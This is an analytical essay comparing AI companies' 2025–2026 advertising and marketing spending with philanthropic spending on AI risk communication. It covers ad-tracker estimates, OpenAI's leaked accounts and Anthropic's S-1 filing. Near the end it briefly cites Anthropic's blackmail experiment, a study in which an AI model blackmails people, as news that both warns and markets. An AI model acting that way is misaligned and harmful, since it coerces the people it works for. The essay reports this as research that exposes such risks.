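MediaRadar estimated that fewer than a dozen top AI companies together spent over $300 million on advertising between October 2024 and October 2025 (Swant, 2025, *The Surprising Advertising Strategy AI Companies Are Investing in to Stand Out*). The article's figures for five products add up to about $198 million. The largest is nearly $77 million for Agentforce, which the software company Salesforce sells to businesses.

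iSpot compiled figures for Marketing Brew (2026) that cover only national linear television in the US, meaning scheduled channels and not streaming.

| Company | MediaRadar, October 2024 to October 2025 | iSpot, 2025 | iSpot, 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $17M (Gemini) | $190.5M | $81.7M |
| Meta | no figure | $65.7M | $64.2M |
| OpenAI | $30M (ChatGPT) | $65.5M | $64.9M |
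| Microsoft | $59M (Copilot) | $61.1M | $34.4M |
| Anthropic | $14.8M (Claude) | $16.5M | $21.1M |
| Salesforce | $77M (Agentforce) | no figure | no figure |

The five companies in iSpot's data spent $399 million on television advertising in 2025, or $338 million without Microsoft. By 20 April 2026 the five had spent another $266 million, two thirds of the 2025 total, and Anthropic had already spent more than in all of 2025.

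That pace may not last, because the period includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second slot cost around $8 million. One slot at that price would make up 38% of Anthropic's television spending to 20 April.

Sensor Tower's estimate is larger and covers a shorter period. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026) reports that AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the US in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's spending rose by 1,184% and OpenAI's by 800%.

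The $1.3 billion in that headline covers digital adverts from January to May 2026 in which any brand promotes an AI feature, so it could include a bank advertising an AI budgeting tool. Using it as a figure for AI companies' own advertising would greatly overstate what they spend.

### Why the estimates disagree

Google is the clearest example of how much estimates of advertising spending differ. MediaRadar's estimate for Gemini is about $17 million, while iSpot's estimate for Google's television advertising alone is 11 times as large.

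Differences in dates can't explain much of that. The two periods overlap for most of 2025, so Google would have had to spend over $170 million on television in roughly the last two months of the year. Missing television data is also an unlikely explanation. Digiday's *From the Super Bowl to the Olympics, AI companies are spending more* (2024) reports that MediaRadar's earlier estimate of AI advertising included television, which accounted for 54% of the spending.

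The most likely reason is that the firms are counting different adverts. Swant's figure covers only Gemini, whereas Marketing Brew describes iSpot's figure as covering Google's AI products in general. If a 30-second advert for a Google phone shows someone using Gemini for 10 seconds, one firm could reasonably code it as a phone advert and the other as an AI advert. The same problem arises in deciding whether a podcast episode about several subjects counts as AI risk communication.

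The other companies' figures may have the opposite problem, because Marketing Brew doesn't say that iSpot limited them to AI products. Meta's $65.7 million, for example, could include adverts for Instagram. Microsoft's two figures, $59 million and $61.1 million, may be close only by coincidence, since one is for Copilot across several media and the other is for television only.

iSpot's television figure for OpenAI is more than double MediaRadar's estimate for ChatGPT in all media. Differences in product definitions shouldn't explain much of this gap, since ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product. If both estimates are right, OpenAI spent at least $35 million on television after MediaRadar's period ended. That is possible, since OpenAI was expanding its advertising quickly, but at least one of the estimates could be wrong.

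MediaRadar's own figures also aren't comparable over time. It estimated $107 million for the first half of 2024, across 575 companies that advertised anything related to AI. IBM, Microsoft and the web-hosting company GoDaddy accounted for 48% of that. The later $300 million figure covers far fewer companies over a longer period, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

MediaRadar's $300 million is the low end of a reasonable range for measured media in 2025. The figure covers a period that starts in October 2024 but falls mostly in 2025. iSpot's $399 million can't be added to it, because MediaRadar has probably counted some of the same television adverts.

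Sensor Tower's estimate suggests a high end for 2025 spending. If the estimated $424 million spent in the first quarter of 2026 was three times the amount a year earlier, spending in the first quarter of 2025 was about $141 million. At that level, the total for 2025 would be $565 million. If spending instead grew at a steady rate to $424 million, the total would be about $900 million. Both totals are extrapolated from two quarters and depend on which companies Sensor Tower counts as AI brands.

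Multiplying $424 million by four gives $1.7 billion, nearly twice the high estimate for 2025. The difference comes entirely from the companies' later growth, so it would be a mistake to compare $1.7 billion with philanthropic spending for 2025.

### OpenAI's reported accounts

Company accounts make it unnecessary to estimate advert prices, but their sales and marketing figures cover much more than adverts. OpenAI's sales and marketing expense rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 (30% of revenue) to $5.73 billion in 2025 (44%), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

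These figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, not from a public filing. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). The US securities regulator reviews a confidential filing, and the company must publish it before marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its filing by early December 2026.

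The leaked figures are still fairly good evidence. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe them as audited and note that the Financial Times verified Zitron's reporting. Sources differ widely on the net loss, which TechSpot puts at nearly $39 billion and Cape Fear Advisors at $60.4 billion. But both give the same operating loss, $20.92 billion. Companies deduct sales and marketing when calculating operating loss, so the disagreement over net loss doesn't affect the $5.73 billion sales and marketing figure.

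Television advertising seems to be a very small part of the line, since iSpot's figure of $65.5 million for OpenAI is only 1.1% of it. Online adverts, sponsorships and production would add to that, but sales staff, events and discounts for new customers probably account for a lot of the rest.

OpenAI's marketing total may also include the cost of free ChatGPT use. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. Some software companies count the cost of serving free users as marketing, because free accounts attract paying customers. The total alone doesn't show whether OpenAI does the same, but if it does, part of its marketing spending goes to the electricity and computing used to answer free users' questions.

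### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on "sales, marketing and partnerships" in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic's public filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is preliminary, and the company may still change it.

The word "partnerships" matters because Anthropic sells many of its services through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books that part as a sales and marketing cost.

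OpenAI's accounting is different, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 marketing expense. For some of its partner sales, OpenAI would record $80 of revenue and no expense. Anthropic's reported marketing spending would then be $20 higher, even if the customer saw no advert in either case.

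Revenue paid to cloud companies could be a large part of the $3.17 billion. Each 1% of Anthropic's first-half revenue that went to them would add about $163 million, nearly eight times iSpot's estimate of Anthropic's television spending up to 20 April. Anthropic has also committed an initial $100 million to a network of partner firms. Sacra's *Anthropic* describes this money as paying for training, technical support and joint market development. Some of it probably belongs under partnerships too.

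Staff costs affect the comparison in the opposite direction. Franzen lists $3.15 billion of personnel expenses separately, so Anthropic's marketing line probably excludes its sales team's pay. OpenAI's reported costs are grouped by function, such as research and marketing, and companies that group costs this way normally include staff pay in each function's total. The sum of the two companies' marketing lines would therefore probably include salaries for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

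Anthropic's marketing spending in 2025 can be estimated at roughly $0.9 billion. This assumes that its marketing line was 19.5% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, and uses 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It is doubtful that the percentage was the same in both periods, because the company grew so fast.

Advertising cost is a much better figure for this purpose. US accounting rules require companies to disclose it, usually in the notes to their accounts. It normally covers producing adverts as well as showing them, and it leaves out cloud companies' commissions. Franzen reports only the broader line. Anthropic's advertising cost for 2025 is probably far smaller than the $0.9 billion estimate.

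According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, replacing its half-year accounts with nine-month accounts. A marketing figure from the amended version would therefore cover three more months than Franzen's.

### Two ratios for 2025

The table shows how many dollars the companies spent for each dollar of philanthropic spending on AI risk communication. The first ratio uses the companies' measured media spending, and the second uses OpenAI's sales and marketing expense, the only reported figure for 2025.

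| Philanthropic count | Philanthropic spending | Against $300M of measured media | Against $900M of measured media | Against OpenAI's $5.73B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $9.1M–$20.6M | 15–33 | 44–99 | 278–630 |
| Apportioned | $14.0M–$37.0M | 8–21 | 24–64 | 155–409 |
| Whole-organisation | $60M–$100M | 3–5 | 9–15 | 57–96 |

Someone could use these figures to claim that companies outspend philanthropy by three to one or by 630 to one. The lower ratio compares philanthropy's whole-organisation count with only the companies' visible adverts. The higher one compares philanthropy's narrow count with a company figure that includes OpenAI's sales costs. Both ratios are unfair because each counts one side's spending broadly and the other's narrowly.

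It is more reasonable to compare AI companies' measured media spending with the apportioned count of philanthropic spending, which gives a ratio between 8 and 64. This probably still understates the difference in total effort, because the apportioned count includes staff and production costs and measured media doesn't.

Adding the estimate for Anthropic would raise every figure in the last column by about 16%. Google, Meta and Microsoft also publish their sales and marketing expenses, but those totals cover search engines, social networks and office software. Including them in full would greatly increase the ratio without adding much information about AI.

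The comparison can also be limited to advertising. MIRI spent $0.35 million on adverts in 2025, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action's campaign cost between $0.1 million and $1 million. FLI's advertising spending was probably between its 2024 figure of $1.9 million and its total 2025 marketing figure of $5.8 million. Including up to $2.7 million of marketing by 80,000 Hours, the total is about $2.3 million to $9.9 million, and the companies spent roughly 30 to 390 times as much. The gap is wider here because much of the donors' money went to making videos and paying staff rather than buying advertising space.

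A single 30-second Super Bowl ad slot cost almost as much as philanthropy spent on telling the public about AI risk in all of 2025, according to the low narrow estimate.

### The case for comparing them

Product adverts can change how people feel about AI without mentioning its dangers. Marketing Brew reports that AI companies want to shape public opinion as well as win customers. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the publication that companies were running a "full-on ad blitz to build trust" because many people doubt that AI will benefit them.

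Google's 2026 Super Bowl advert showed a mother and son using Gemini to picture their new home. A viewer who comes to associate AI with family life might be less receptive to a video about AI escaping human control, even though the two messages don't directly contradict each other. Microsoft ran adverts with a similar aim in 2024, showing an elderly runner and a pregnant weightlifter using Copilot. Andrew Panay, whose company made them, told Digiday that the goal was to make AI more relatable.

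Some of the money spent on AI advertising may not be new. Eric Haggstrom of the research firm Advertiser Perceptions asked in 2024 whether companies such as Google were increasing their advertising or just moving money from other products. This is a good objection to claims that the industry has launched a huge new persuasion effort, but it matters less for what the public sees. If Google moves $50 million from phone adverts to Gemini adverts, people see $50 million more advertising for AI, regardless of Google's total budget.

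### The case against

Most of the adverts are meant to sell something, which affects their subject. Anthropic promised in its Super Bowl campaign that Claude would stay free of adverts, after OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT. The campaign was about which chatbot to use, so it could persuade someone to switch to Claude and leave them just as worried about AI.

The same objection applies even more strongly to business software such as Salesforce's Agentforce. Its ads are meant to sell managers a customer-service tool, and it is hard to see why they should count as the other side of a debate about human extinction. Excluding Agentforce lowers MediaRadar's figure from $300 million to about $223 million, and the lowest set of ratios for the apportioned count from 8–21 to 6–16.

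A stricter comparison would match spending on AI risk communication only with industry campaigns about AI policy or safety. Build American AI's $10 million campaign is one example, and it is about the size of the low narrow estimate. The two sides could then look nearly equal, although one campaign is far from a full count of the industry's advocacy. The ratio therefore depends more on whether a cheerful chatbot advert counts as an argument that AI is safe than on accounting. Such an advert is a weak argument at most, so a total that counts every dollar of product advertising as opposition to safety advocates will mislead people.

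Spending is also a poor measure of persuasion, because adverts can make people like AI less. According to Marketing Brew, consumers' reactions to the AI adverts at the 2026 Super Bowl, where a slot can cost $8 million, were "sharply negative". In 2024, critics said that Google's Olympics advert "Dear Sydney", in which Gemini helps a child write to an athlete, devalued creativity. But some surveys have found growing belief in AI's benefits, so some of the advertising may work.

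AI companies and donors also pay very different prices for people's attention. If 100 million people watch an $8 million Super Bowl slot for 30 seconds, the advertiser gets about six minutes of viewing per dollar. Mox cited 120 minutes per dollar for AI safety videos. At those rates, a company would have to spend about 19 times as much as a donor to get the same viewing time. That ratio is within the 8 to 64 range for measured media.

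Even so, philanthropists and AI companies may not reach equal audiences. Much of the philanthropic money pays for things other than videos, and most television slots cost far less than one during the Super Bowl. People choose to watch a 40-minute explainer, so many of them may already be interested in AI risk, while an advert during a game reaches people who tuned in for the football.

### Press coverage that nobody pays for

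Both sides get a lot of publicity they don't pay for. In autumn 2025, Anthropic ran a café in New York that gave away caps with the word "thinking" on them. Swant reports that it drew big crowds and went viral. Anthropic's accounts would include the cost of the caps and the café, but the company paid nothing extra for the posts and news stories. Measured-media figures would probably leave out the event.

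Safety advocates benefit in the same way. For example, Stop AI's volunteers and MIRI's staff have both had national coverage. The philanthropic total includes the salary of a press officer who arranges an interview, but not the value of the airtime.

Some news coverage both warns the public about AI risk and markets an AI company, so it can't sensibly be counted as only one or the other. For example, a story about Anthropic's blackmail experiment warns readers that AI could behave dangerously and also introduces them to Anthropic as a company that looks for such problems.

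Public relations firms have sometimes valued news coverage at the price of the same amount of advertising space. This method would count a front-page article attacking OpenAI as valuable publicity for OpenAI. It would be more useful to count articles and broadcasts by what they tell people about AI's dangers, but that count wouldn't be in dollars, so it couldn't be added to either side of the ratio.
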